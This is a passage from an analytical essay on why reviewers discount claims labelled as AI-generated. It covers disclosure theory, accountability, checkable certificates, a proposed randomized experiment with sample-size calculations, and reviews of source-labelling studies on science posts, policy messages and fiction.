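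Showing reviewers the source label later could reduce this effect. In the model, an applicant from the less favoured group does better in both kinds of market if the decision maker learns the group only after choosing how much to read. A journal could likewise ask reviewers to test what they can before it shows them the label. They could then use the label to judge the parts they couldn't test.

### When the claimant withholds the evidence

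A reviewer can't check a claim if the claimant withholds the data or code, but she can still learn something from the refusal. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost.

Suppose ten laboratories have evidence ranging in strength from 1 to 10, with one at each level. If reviewers assume that any laboratory that stays silent has average evidence, 5.5, then those at 6 or above gain by releasing theirs. The average among the silent laboratories drops to 3, so those at 4 and 5 release theirs too. The average then drops to 2, and the process continues until only the weakest laboratory stays silent. A reader who understands this will assume that anyone who stays silent has the weakest evidence.

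The argument depends on release being cheap, on readers being able to verify what they receive, and on readers knowing that the claimant has the evidence. Real cases seldom meet all these conditions, so silence usually lowers the probability of a claim without settling it. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, and that claimants release their data with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability that the claim is true, given silence, is

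(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

Now suppose that privacy law stops nearly everyone from releasing data, so that the two probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.02:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.48

When an obstacle keeps claimants from sharing evidence, a reviewer learns almost nothing from their silence, because honest claimants are nearly as likely to be silent as dishonest or careless ones. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether the obstacle would have stopped someone with a true claim. Privacy is a good reason for a hospital to withhold patient records but a poor reason to withhold the analysis code, which need not contain any patient data. An AI agent that runs experiments on a computer can usually keep a log of its commands, so its operators need a reason, such as trade secrets, for not sharing the log.

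The same inference applies to people. With the earlier priors of 0.8 for the human claim and 0.4 for the AI claim, silence when release is easy lowers the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.14. At the stakes used above, the reviewer then gains nothing on average by accepting the human claim on trust. If privacy law prevents release, the probabilities fall only slightly, to 0.79 and 0.38.

Releasing files can be evidence for a claim even before anyone opens them. In the first case, where release took little effort, it raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8. But this holds only while claimants expect someone to check the files. If they learn that reviewers never run the code, those with false claims can upload anything without risk, and release is no longer evidence.

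An author who used no AI has no easy way to prove it, so Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning gives reviewers no grounds to infer anything from a missing statement about AI use.

People often fail to infer bad news from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly judged how receivers would respond. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

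This mistake can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 0.6 probability that a claim is true and ignores the silence of a claimant who could easily have released the data. She accepts the claim, expecting to gain 2 points, but the true probability is 0.27, so she loses 4.5 on average. Reviewers know more about their fields than players do about a laboratory game, which may make them more suspicious. But they rarely get the feedback that Jin and colleagues found to matter, because withheld data usually stay withheld. A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence", and journals could help reviewers in the same way by printing the stated reason for withholding data beside the claim.

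### Who answers for the claim

A reader who can neither check a claim nor see the evidence for it may still trust it because somebody has vouched for it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that text from a language model lacks this support.

TsviBT argues that because most of what people tell each other is hard to verify, listeners need speakers to stake some reputation on what they assert. Listeners remember who was right about which subjects, ask follow-up questions, and trace rumours to their origin. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, for example, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. According to TsviBT, when a language model produces a text, there is no one to question and no one whose record suffers if the text is wrong. A person who posts it as if they had written it misleads readers about what backing it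 has. TsviBT says this would be true even if language models had minds, because the text still wouldn't be the poster's own testimony.

TsviBT rejects the idea that "text screens off thought", which seems to contradict Yudkowsky's view that argument screens off authority, but the two are compatible if they concern different claims. One commenter on the post compared a collection of war veterans' personal stories with a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. An easily verified counterexample would be just as valuable if a language model had found it, but the veterans' stories would be worthless if a model had made them up, because their value depends on somebody having lived through the events.

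Other commenters thought the post overclaimed, pointing out that current models do correct their own work and look things up. This doesn't refute the point about reputation, because a model can investigate a question without being accountable for the result.

A better reply is that a laboratory or a human co-author can vouch for the claim. Another commenter compared publishing a model's text to hiring a ghostwriter, where whoever publishes the words takes responsibility for them. A company that announces a result from its AI system has a reputation to lose, and its staff can answer questions. TsviBT partly agrees, saying the objection weakens as a person reworks the text.

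The value of a co-author's signature depends on which claims she would refuse to sign. Suppose she signs 90% of the true claims an AI system brings her and 30% of the false ones. Her signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.4 to 0.67. That is enough for the reviewer to accept the claim if checking it is impractical. If she signs everything, the ratio is 1 and her signature is no evidence that the claim is true.

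Reputation gives a claimant a reason to be selective only if someone might catch her mistakes. Suppose she gains 1 point from a publication and loses 10 if others show that the claim is false. An unchecked AI claim has a 0.6 chance of being false. If others would expose a false claim one time in ten, her expected loss is 0.6 points, so she gains on average by signing without checking. If they would expose it half the time, her expected loss is 3 points, and she should check the claim herself or decline to sign.

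Accountability is therefore weakest for the claims where readers need it most, those that nobody can ever check. A signature on the hospital finding would mean more if an auditor could later inspect the records, even if the reviewer could not.

AI systems can also build a track record, since users can count how often a model's claims hold up. But developers replace models every few months, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The company or co-author behind a claim lasts longer than a model version and has something to lose if the claim is wrong.

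### Claims that come with their own check

Some designs remove the need to trust a source by requiring it to supply the means of checking its claim. The source does the difficult work and leaves the reviewer almost none, so the AI-generated label has no effect on the verdict.

George Necula, a computer scientist, described one such design, proof-carrying code, in 1997. It is meant to let people run a stranger's program safely. The recipient publishes a rule, such as that the program may read only the memory set aside for it. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof like any other formalised proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the rule.

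The guarantee covers only the published rule. A program can stay within its own memory and still compute the wrong answer.

Certifying algorithms apply a similar idea to answers. Along with each result, the algorithm produces a certificate that makes the result easy to verify. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 299 and 221 is 13. A reader can confirm that 13 divides both numbers, but she might worry that a larger number does too. The program therefore also reports that

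3 × 299 − 4 × 221 = 13

Any number that divides both 299 and 221 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 13 and can't be larger than 13. The reader can confirm this with a little arithmetic, without knowing anything about the program.

Certificates can also support negative answers. Suppose a host asks a program to divide her guests between two rooms so that no two people who have quarrelled share a room. If this is possible, the program can list who goes where. If it is impossible, the program can identify a ring of guests, odd in number, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be in different rooms, but alternating rooms around an odd ring always puts two neighbours together.

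Passed tests can look like a certificate without being one. *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026) criticises programmers who let language models write the tests for their code, calling the result "tests as ceremony" rather than an application of the scientific method. If a model misinterprets the task, the same mistake may end up in both the program and the tests, and everything will pass. The reviewer would have to trust the model's choice of tests, whereas the equation for 299 and 221 is conclusive whoever supplies it.

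Certificates of this kind exist only for claims that someone can state exactly and check by calculation. No calculation on the published figures can show that the patients in the hospital study existed. The hospital could instead let an independent statistician run the reviewer's own analysis on the records. The reviewer would then have to trust the statistician and the people who entered the data, but no longer the claimant's analysis.

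## Predictions that separate a rational discount from prejudice

A reviewer who has confirmed the equation for 299 and 221 has no reason to doubt it because an AI system supplied it. If she still rates it as less likely to be true than she would have without knowing its source, doubt about the evidence can't explain the difference. Few research claims come with such a certificate, so explaining why reviewers mark down AI work requires looking at how the discount changes with the claim, the reviewer and the source.

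The earlier calculations give seven predictions about those changes. The table shows what to expect under a rational discount, an inaccurate belief and blanket prejudice.

| What to look at | Rational discount | Inaccurate belief | Blanket prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The discount after a decisive check | Nearly vanishes | Nearly vanishes | Stays |
| 2. Reviewers with the skill, time and access to check | Smaller discount | Smaller discount | Same discount as everyone else |
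| 3. Release of data, code or a formalised proof | Shrinks the discount | Shrinks the discount | Makes no difference |
| 4. Checking effort and the verdict afterwards | The label mainly affects effort | The label mainly affects effort | The label affects the verdict even after the same check |
| 5. Qualities visible on the page, such as clarity | No discount | No discount | Discount |
| 6. A human source with an equally poor record | Same discount | Same discount only if the reviewer believes the records are equal | Larger discount for the AI system |
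| 7. How well ratings predict later outcomes | Labelled ratings do better for uncheckable claims, and no better for checked ones | Labelled ratings may do worse for uncheckable claims, and about equally well for checked ones | Labelled ratings do worse for checked claims |

### Where the predictions come from

With priors of 0.8 for people and 0.4 for the AI system, the strong check reduced the discount from 0.20 to 0.009. The check is almost as effective when the prior is mistaken. A reviewer who wrongly thinks that only 20% of the AI system's claims are true starts with a discount of 0.30, which the same check cuts to 0.03. Only the reviewer who always takes off twenty points still has a discount of 0.20 after the check.

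By the same arithmetic, the discount should depend on a reviewer's skill and access. A programmer who can run the code has the strong check, while a reader who can only skim the paper has the weak one and should keep a discount of 0.19. But programmers may also know more about the AI system's record or like such systems more, so a smaller discount among them is weak evidence that they checked anything. A better test would be to give randomly chosen reviewers the time and the files.

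At the release rates assumed earlier, 0.8 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones, releasing the files is enough to reduce the discount from 0.20 to 0.13. Running the code or reading the formal statement of a theorem should then remove most of the remaining discount.

An AI label can raise or lower the amount of checking, depending on how selective the reviewer is, as Bartoš and colleagues found with landlords and employers. A difference in checking therefore can't rule out prejudice. Suppose a reviewer dislikes AI work, so that accepting a true AI claim is worth 5 points to her instead of 10. Checking the claim is then worth 2 points instead of 4, and if she values the effort of checking at 3 points, she will reject the claim unread. Her verdicts on AI and human claims after the same check are better evidence about prejudice than her decision to skip a check.

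Readers can judge clarity directly, without inferring it from the source. In the formula for noisy signals, γ is close to 1 for clarity, so the group average should hardly matter. A lower clarity score under an AI label therefore raises a suspicion of prejudice, though a reader who doubts a result may sincerely find its explanation less clear. The label can legitimately affect credit, so a study should ask about credit separately.

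If the discount follows the record, an AI system and a human team that have both been right 40% of the time should get the same rating for the same uncheckable claim, provided that their errors are equally hard to spot. Telling reviewers the record helps, but a short record may not fully override their earlier beliefs. Suppose a reviewer starts out as if she had already seen ten claims from each source, with eight true from the human team and two from the AI system. After she learns that each source was right in 20 of 50 cases, she estimates that the human team is right 47% of the time and the AI system 37%. If the record is instead 200 of 500, her estimates are 41% and 40%. A ten-point gap after the short record could therefore be entirely due to her earlier beliefs.

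The Brier score can measure accuracy for the prediction about later outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If half the claims come from each source, a blind reviewer who always says 0.6 scores 0.240 on average, while a reviewer who sees the label and says 0.8 or 0.4 depending on the source scores 0.200. After the strong check, the scores are 0.032 and 0.030, so the label barely improves accuracy.

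Mistaken beliefs can reverse the result. If 70% of claims from both sources are true, a blind reviewer who says 0.7 scores 0.21 on the AI claims, while a labelled reviewer who says 0.5 scores 0.25. A prejudiced reviewer can also be right by luck, if her discount matches the real difference in base rates. Her ratings of uncheckable claims would then look rational, and only her ratings of checked claims would reveal the prejudice.

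### Why inaccurate beliefs look like prejudice

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, showed that a gap in treatment cannot reveal its own cause. In their model an employer sees a noisy test score and hires a worker whose expected productivity reaches some standard. For a reviewer judging papers, the lowest score she will accept is

cutoff = u + (τ ÷ η) × (u − μ)

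Here u is the true quality the reviewer requires of a paper, and μ is the average quality she expects from its source. τ is how tightly she believes the source's papers cluster around that average, and η is how precise she believes the test is. The same cutoff can come from a reviewer who dislikes AI papers and sets a higher u for them, or from one who only expects them to be worse and so has a lower μ.

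Suppose τ ÷ η is 0.5 and she accepts human papers that score at least 6.5 on a test, but AI papers only if they score at least 7.3. The table gives three explanations for the higher cutoff and shows what each implies if she can average two independent tests of the same kind, which halves τ ÷ η, or as many tests as she likes.

| Papers and explanation | Standard u | Expected quality μ | Cutoff, one test | Two tests | Unlimited tests |
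|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| AI papers, low expectations only | 6.0 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 6.65 | 6.0 |
| AI papers, low expectations and some dislike | 6.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.75 | 6.2 |
| AI papers, dislike only | 6.53 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.92 | 6.53 |

One test isn't enough to tell the three explanations apart, even for an observer who learns how good the papers really are. If AI papers also turn out to average 5, an analyst who assumes the reviewer knew this will conclude that she dislikes them, even if she sincerely expected 3.4. Bohren and colleagues show that data on outcomes can rule out only one explanation, accurate beliefs without dislike. They examined 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination. Of these, 49 tried to separate preferences from beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

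Their own experiment shows how far this can mislead. They recruited 589 people to answer 50 maths questions and 577 others to act as employers, who offered wages based on short profiles. Employers offered Indian workers an average of 32.85 cents and Americans 30.71 cents, although Americans had averaged 37.0 correct answers and Indians 36.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Employers believed that Indians had averaged 34.8 correct answers and Americans 32.1, which is more than enough to explain the wage gap, but under the usual analysis the gap would count as prejudice against Americans.

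Bohren and colleagues then told employers the true averages, and the extra pay for Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.07 cents. Such information should sway people who are sincerely mistaken, but probably not people whose belief is an excuse for dislike. The researchers did not ask about beliefs again, so the remaining gap could reflect preference or incomplete learning. Employers might also have invented beliefs to justify their earlier offers, but those with a large financial incentive to be accurate gave nearly the same answers as the rest.

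### Which predictions survive

Five of the seven predictions can count against blanket prejudice without any measurement of reviewers' beliefs, because a reviewer who has the wrong base rate should behave like one who has the right one. They concern decisive checks, able reviewers, released evidence, verdicts after checking, and clarity. For example, if the discount disappears after a decisive check, blanket prejudice is the wrong explanation, but the reviewer may still have had the wrong base rate.

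The check has to be decisive because a weaker one shrinks the gap even when dislike is the only cause. In the bottom row of the table, the difference from the human cutoff falls from 0.80 with one test to 0.67 with two, but never below 0.53. Comparing one test with two can still identify the standard u, which is twice the two-test cutoff minus the one-test cutoff. Bohren and colleagues prove that this works only when the extra evidence is of the same kind. If the first test is a code run and the second is an expert's opinion, the reviewer may think one is more informative about AI papers and the other about human papers, and the calculation fails.

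A discount that remains after a claim passes a check is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may wrongly believe that false AI claims pass far more often than false human ones. An experimenter therefore has to ask reviewers about false-pass rates as well as base rates.

Measuring reviewers' beliefs matters much more for the predictions about a source's record and later outcomes than for the others. Without this measurement, an analyst can't tell whether a reviewer who treats two equally unreliable sources differently is prejudiced or doesn't know their records. Once the reviewer states a base rate of error for each source, the analyst can calculate the discount those rates imply and then compare them with the true rates.

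Reviewers may also care about things other than whether a claim is true. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, asked conference reviewers how well they expected a paper to do, how engaging the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would benefit from it. A reviewer might prefer a human paper because a young researcher needs the place on the programme. That preference can remain however thoroughly the claim is checked, so it would look like prejudice in an overall rating. Asking reviewers for the probability that the claim is true should exclude it.

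### Traps in the comparison

Ceiling effects can hide prejudice. On a five-point scale, a reviewer may give 5 to every claim that passes a strong check, even if the AI label makes her trust some of them less. Asking for a probability helps, but answers can still cluster near 1.

An experimenter can keep answers away from the top of the scale, which could hide a fixed discount, by asking about a compound claim, such as that the program is correct and that a fair coin, already tossed out of sight, landed heads. With the usual priors, the probability should be 0.3 blind and 0.2 with the AI label. After a perfect check shows that the program is correct, it should be 0.5 in both cases. A reviewer who takes off twenty points regardless of the check would answer 0.5 blind and 0.3 with the label.

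Even this can't detect prejudice that takes the form of extra doubt. If hostility leads a reviewer to divide the odds of every AI claim by six, her ratings will match those of a reviewer who sincerely believes in a lower base rate, and checking the claim will shrink both discounts equally. An experimenter could only distinguish the two reviewers by asking each what base rate she assumes and seeing whether she revises it when shown a long, credible track record.

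Surprising claims cause the opposite problem, because a rational discount can grow after a check. With the earlier priors of 0.2 and 0.04, the discount rises from 0.08 to 0.28 after a check with a likelihood ratio of 10. Researchers can avoid mistaking this growth for prejudice by using ordinary claims for which the blind and labelled priors add up to at least 1. They can also ask each reviewer for her prior and calculate how large her discount should be after the check.

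Blind reviewers may also guess the source. One who is 80% sure that a claim came from the AI system starts at 0.48 instead of 0.6, which cuts the measured discount from 0.20 to 0.08. Uchida invited blind reviewers to guess the authors, and most guesses were wrong. She also got similar results when she repeated her main analysis on the 83% of submissions that were not available online. Guesses about AI involvement are harder to correct for, because a reader who thinks a text is bad may guess "AI" for that reason. Dropping those readers would bias the comparison. It would be better to rewrite every claim in the same plain format before rating begins, and to use the guesses only to check how well this hid the source.

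Another difficulty with comparing published theorems and hospital findings is that they differ in field, importance and plausibility as well as in checkability. AI systems may also have a better record in one field than in the other. A small discount for theorems and a large one for hospital findings would fit the argument, but the same result could occur because mathematicians are more relaxed about AI than doctors. A study can avoid these problems by using the same claims throughout and varying only whether the reviewer can check them.

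### A proposed experiment

Uchida's design is a good starting point because two blind and two non-blind reviewers scored each of 657 conference submissions. The experiment proposed here also randomizes which claims come with a working check for reviewers to use.

| | Check available | No check available |
|---|---|---|
| True source label shown | Rate, with the option to test | Rate from the text alone |
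| Source label hidden | Rate, with the option to test | Rate from the text alone |

Each claim would state that a short program gives the right answer for every input in some range. People would have written half of the programs and an AI system the other half. The experimenters would know from exhaustive tests which claims were true, so they could compare the reviewers' ratings with the truth. They would tell reviewers that the two sources were equally common, but not how often each was right. Every label would be accurate, so nobody would be deceived.

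The check would be a tool that runs the program on inputs the reviewer chooses and shows the correct answers beside its output. Before the study, the experimenters would measure how often false claims from each source went undetected in a typical session with the tool. They would tell reviewers that they had removed the tool from some claims at random. Otherwise a reviewer might lower her rating because she thought the author was withholding the means to test the program.

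Each reviewer would see labels on all of her claims or on none, because a mix might draw attention to the study's purpose. She would have the tool for a random half of the claims. She would give each claim a probability of being true and separate scores for clarity, importance and credit. Her pay would depend on the squared error of her probabilities, so she would earn the most on average by stating what she believed.

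The software would log how long each reviewer spent on each claim, whether she opened the tool and how many inputs she tried. On a few extra claims, every reviewer would have to run the same fixed set of tests and see the result before answering. This is needed because reviewers who choose to check may differ from those who don't, and may choose claims that look suspicious. When everyone has seen the same test results, any remaining effect of the label is on the verdict rather than on the effort spent checking.

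After the ratings, each reviewer would estimate how many of 100 claims from each source were true and how many false ones would pass the test. Asking earlier might make reviewers think more about the label. The experimenters would then show half the reviewers a long, accurate record for each source and ask everyone to rate a second batch of claims.

If the base rates reviewers state are close to the true ones and explain the discount on claims without a check, the discount is rational. If the stated rates explain the discount but are far from the true ones, reviewers hold an inaccurate belief, and the discount should move in the right direction once they see the record. If reviewers still discount the probability that a claim is true after the compulsory test, and their stated beliefs about the test can't explain this, that would be good evidence of prejudice.

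### How many ratings it needs

The experiment needs far more ratings to show that a check shrinks the discount than to show that a discount exists. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the formulas. With N ratings divided equally among the groups, and σ as the standard deviation of the ratings, the standard errors are

label effect: 2σ ÷ √N

interaction: 4σ ÷ √N

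The interaction is the label effect without the check minus the label effect with it. A study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true effect is 2.8 times its standard error. For a label effect of 0.3σ, this gives N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.3)², or about 350. Replacing the 2 with a 4 gives the interaction figures.

| Effect to detect | Size in standard deviations | Independent ratings needed |
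|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 0.3 | about 350 |
| Interaction of the same size | 0.3 | about 1,400 |
| Interaction half as large | 0.15 | about 5,600 |

If probabilities vary between ratings with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a discount of 0.3σ is 7.5 points. The experiment would need about 1,400 ratings if access to the check removed that discount completely. If half the reviewers ignored the tool, access would only halve the average discount, and the experiment would need 5,600. The statistics blog Data Colada covers an intermediate case, in which a condition removes 70% of an effect. Detecting that reduction requires eight times as many participants as the study that found the effect, or about 2,800 ratings here.

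A study with only 350 ratings would have about a 10% chance of detecting the smaller interaction. Because only an unusually large estimate would be significant, a significant estimate would on average be more than three times the true value. The check would then seem to remove about 0.5σ, which is more than the whole original discount, when it really removed 0.15σ.

Data Colada also warns against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose the label lowers ratings by 0.25σ without the check and 0.15σ with it, each with a standard error of 0.10σ. Only the 0.25σ effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.10σ with a standard error of 0.14σ, so the study has not shown that the check made any difference or that reviewers are prejudiced. With 5,600 ratings, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.10σ, so an estimate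 near zero would be evidence that the check hardly reduced the discount.

These figures count only ratings of AI claims, and they treat the ratings as independent. Peer-review scores are noisy. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of 530 conference submissions, found that only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because of that noise. In Uchida's experiment, two reviewers' scores for the same paper under the same conditions had a correlation of only about 0.25. A gap between a single paper's blind and labelled scores therefore means little.

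Even this modest correlation matters if the experimenters show some claims only with labels and others only without. With 20 ratings per claim, they would need 1 + 19 × 0.25, or 5.75, times as many ratings, raising the 350 needed for a label effect to about 2,000. Rating every claim under all four conditions avoids this, because strong and weak claims then affect each condition equally. It also helps if every reviewer rates claims both with and without the tool, because a reviewer's general severity then cancels out of the interaction. If each reviewer rated ten AI claims, 560 reviewers would supply the 5,600 ratings. They would also rate the human claims.

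## Experiments that put an AI label on the same text

Several research groups have shown people the same text with different source labels. Because the labels were assigned at random, any systematic difference in the ratings comes from the label. The studies differ in what readers had to judge, so they can test different predictions.

### True and false science posts

In a study in China in spring 2024, 433 people recruited through the survey platform Credamo read eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a site run by the China Association for Science and Technology had debunked. The survey software placed a red line reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" above a random selection of the posts. Readers rated the credibility of each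 post from 1 to 5.

The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought the label would make people read more carefully. They don't state the size of the rise for false posts, but their coefficients appear to imply about 0.71 points. If so, the label raised credibility by 0.25 points on average, a negative provenance discount, and narrowed the gap between true and false posts by 0.92 points.

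The researchers explain the result in two steps. Readers first take the AI label as a sign of objectivity, so they accept false statements that sound factual. Those who read on then look for expertise, accountability and a good explanation, and rate the true posts lower because they see AI as competent but cold. The researchers suggest that favourable attitudes to AI in China strengthen the first step, which might explain why Western studies have mostly found that labels lower ratings.

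They didn't measure either step, and it isn't clear why objectivity should matter more for the false posts and coldness for the true ones. A simpler explanation is that the label made readers rely less on how convincing a post looked, which corresponds to a flatter slope in Aigner and Cain's formula for noisy signals. If readers gave unlabelled true posts a 4 and unlabelled false ones a 2, the ratings with the label would be 3.79 and 2.71, so a difference in how convincing the posts looked would count about half as much. The label would not change the rating of a post that readers rated at about 3.5 without it. If that is roughly the credibility they expect of an average post, the flatter slope explains both changes.

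The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because of how the posts were chosen. In a pretest with 50 people, the researchers kept true posts only if they scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts only if they scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the true posts were also the convincing ones. Testing a false post that looked convincing would separate the explanations. The label should lower its credibility if readers are discounting how convincing a post looks, and raise it if they trust false claims more because they see machines as objective. A third possibility is that the red warning made people unsure, so they chose answers nearer the middle of the scale.

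The results on readers' attitudes only partly fit the flatter slope. Someone who expects less of AI posts should mark them all down by a similar amount, whether they are true or false. Readers with more negative attitudes to AI penalised labelled true posts more on both topics, and gave labelled false posts about food a smaller boost. For false posts about disease, their attitudes made no significant difference.

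Whatever caused the readers' reaction to the label, the posts didn't justify it. GPT-4 had written all eight, so the label carried no information about which were true, and a reader who knew this would have ignored it. The readers didn't know, and may have assumed that people wrote the unlabelled posts. Their reaction therefore seems to reflect an inaccurate belief more than a rational discount, and it made their ratings a worse guide to which posts were true. AI posts on the real Weibo might still be harder to judge by appearance than human ones, but this experiment could not show that.

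The experiment also weakly tests the prediction that people who can better check a claim rely less on the label. The researchers asked readers how important each topic was to them and how much they already knew about it. More involved readers were no less affected by the label in any of the four tests, and in one the label raised the credibility of false posts more for them. The test is weak because readers who care about eye disease can't necessarily tell whether a post about it is accurate.

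### News and policy arguments

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a small discount in an unusually representative sample of the British public. The study showed 3,861 adults, drawn at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also lowered interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale, but did not significantly change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

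The article contained claims that readers could have looked up, such as that 500 people in a Welsh trial were receiving £1,600 a month, but the survey gave them no way to do so. We would expect a discount on accuracy here under all three explanations. Wang and colleagues did not ask participants how often they thought ChatGPT got its facts wrong, so we can't compare the discount with the one those beliefs would justify.

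One result suggests that the dislike behind the discount wasn't fixed. Before reading the article, a random half of the sample read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. This reduced the effect of the label by 0.160 points. If the groups were equal in size, the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the introduction would make the discount larger. They suggest that it made the technology seem more normal, and that unfamiliarity accounts for part of the usual discount. But the introduction didn't cover error rates, so people may have become more comfortable with ChatGPT without learning how accurate it is.

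*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found no discount. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

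The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger. The AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points. Judgements of accuracy and willingness to share the message didn't differ significantly either, although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed the label. But the messages persuaded older readers less with the AI label than with the human one.

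The study was probably large enough to detect a discount on accuracy like the British one, which would be about 4 points on this scale. If accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, groups of this size would reveal such a drop about nine times in ten. The wording of the label may explain the difference, because "expert" implies that the source is reliable and so gives readers less reason to discount it. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that the messages relied on logic and evidence, which readers find credible whoever wrote them.

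That second explanation resembles Yudkowsky's claim that argument screens off authority. But because the readers couldn't confirm the evidence in the messages, naming an expert as the author should have made them more confident than naming no author, and the human expert label had no significant effect on accuracy judgements either. Readers may have paid little attention to who wrote the message, in which case we can learn little from the result about how people weigh a claim's source against a check of the claim.

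### Fiction, where there are no facts to verify

A short story makes no factual claim that a reader needs to verify. If readers rate it lower under an AI label, they can't be discounting it for unverified facts.

The largest series of experiments found such a penalty. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants. Most of the texts were poems and stories by ChatGPT, but some readers were told that a person had written them. Readers gave the texts lower ratings when they believed a machine had written them. The penalty persisted across poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and stories about humans, animals and aliens. Dolan does not report its size.

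Raj and his co-authors tried to remove the penalty by having people read about the impressive abilities of AI systems and by giving the software a name and a gender, but neither worked reliably. In an experiment with 3,590 people, some readers judged a text as art and others judged it on qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups rated the text lower when it was labeled as AI-written. Under the prediction about visible qualities, this is evidence for blanket prejudice, because readers can see for themselves whether a story is coherent.

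Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, also asked about something visible on the page. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus journey in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of the styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".

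| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they saw no labels. Correct labels removed that preference, and swapped labels increased it. The difference between the two labelled conditions was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models, which matters for any journal or conference that uses such models to review papers.

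Some of the human result may be due to Queneau's reputation rather than GPT-4's. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found much the same bias, but only AI models took part. Some styles are also easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm that a lipogram avoids its forbidden letter, while careful readers may disagree about what makes a passage "noble". If people rely less on labels when they can check the text, the label should matter less for the lipogram, but the overall figure of 13.7 points combines both kinds of style.

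Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. They asked 254 Americans to rate one of two stories of about 200 words written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or was missing. The average rating, on a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

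The study was too small to rule out a penalty. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the human and AI labels runs from about 0.2 points in favour of the AI label to 0.6 in favour of the human one. The sample also left out 43 people who couldn't remember the stated author, so the ratings come from those who noticed the label.

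### Whether readers value effort for its own sake

Readers who enjoy a story less when it is labelled as AI-written aren't necessarily prejudiced. They may value human effort for its own sake, just as they may prefer a hand-knitted jumper to an identical one from a factory. A reader with this preference isn't mistaken about the story, and checking the text can't change her mind, because she values how it was made. The equivalent in research is credit, which also depends on who did the work.

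Some of the evidence supports this reply. Of the possible reasons Raj and his co-authors measured, perceived authenticity explained the penalty best. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Among readers who saw the AI label, those who thought the story had taken longer tended to enjoy it more, with a correlation of 0.37. But they may have assumed it took longer because they liked it.

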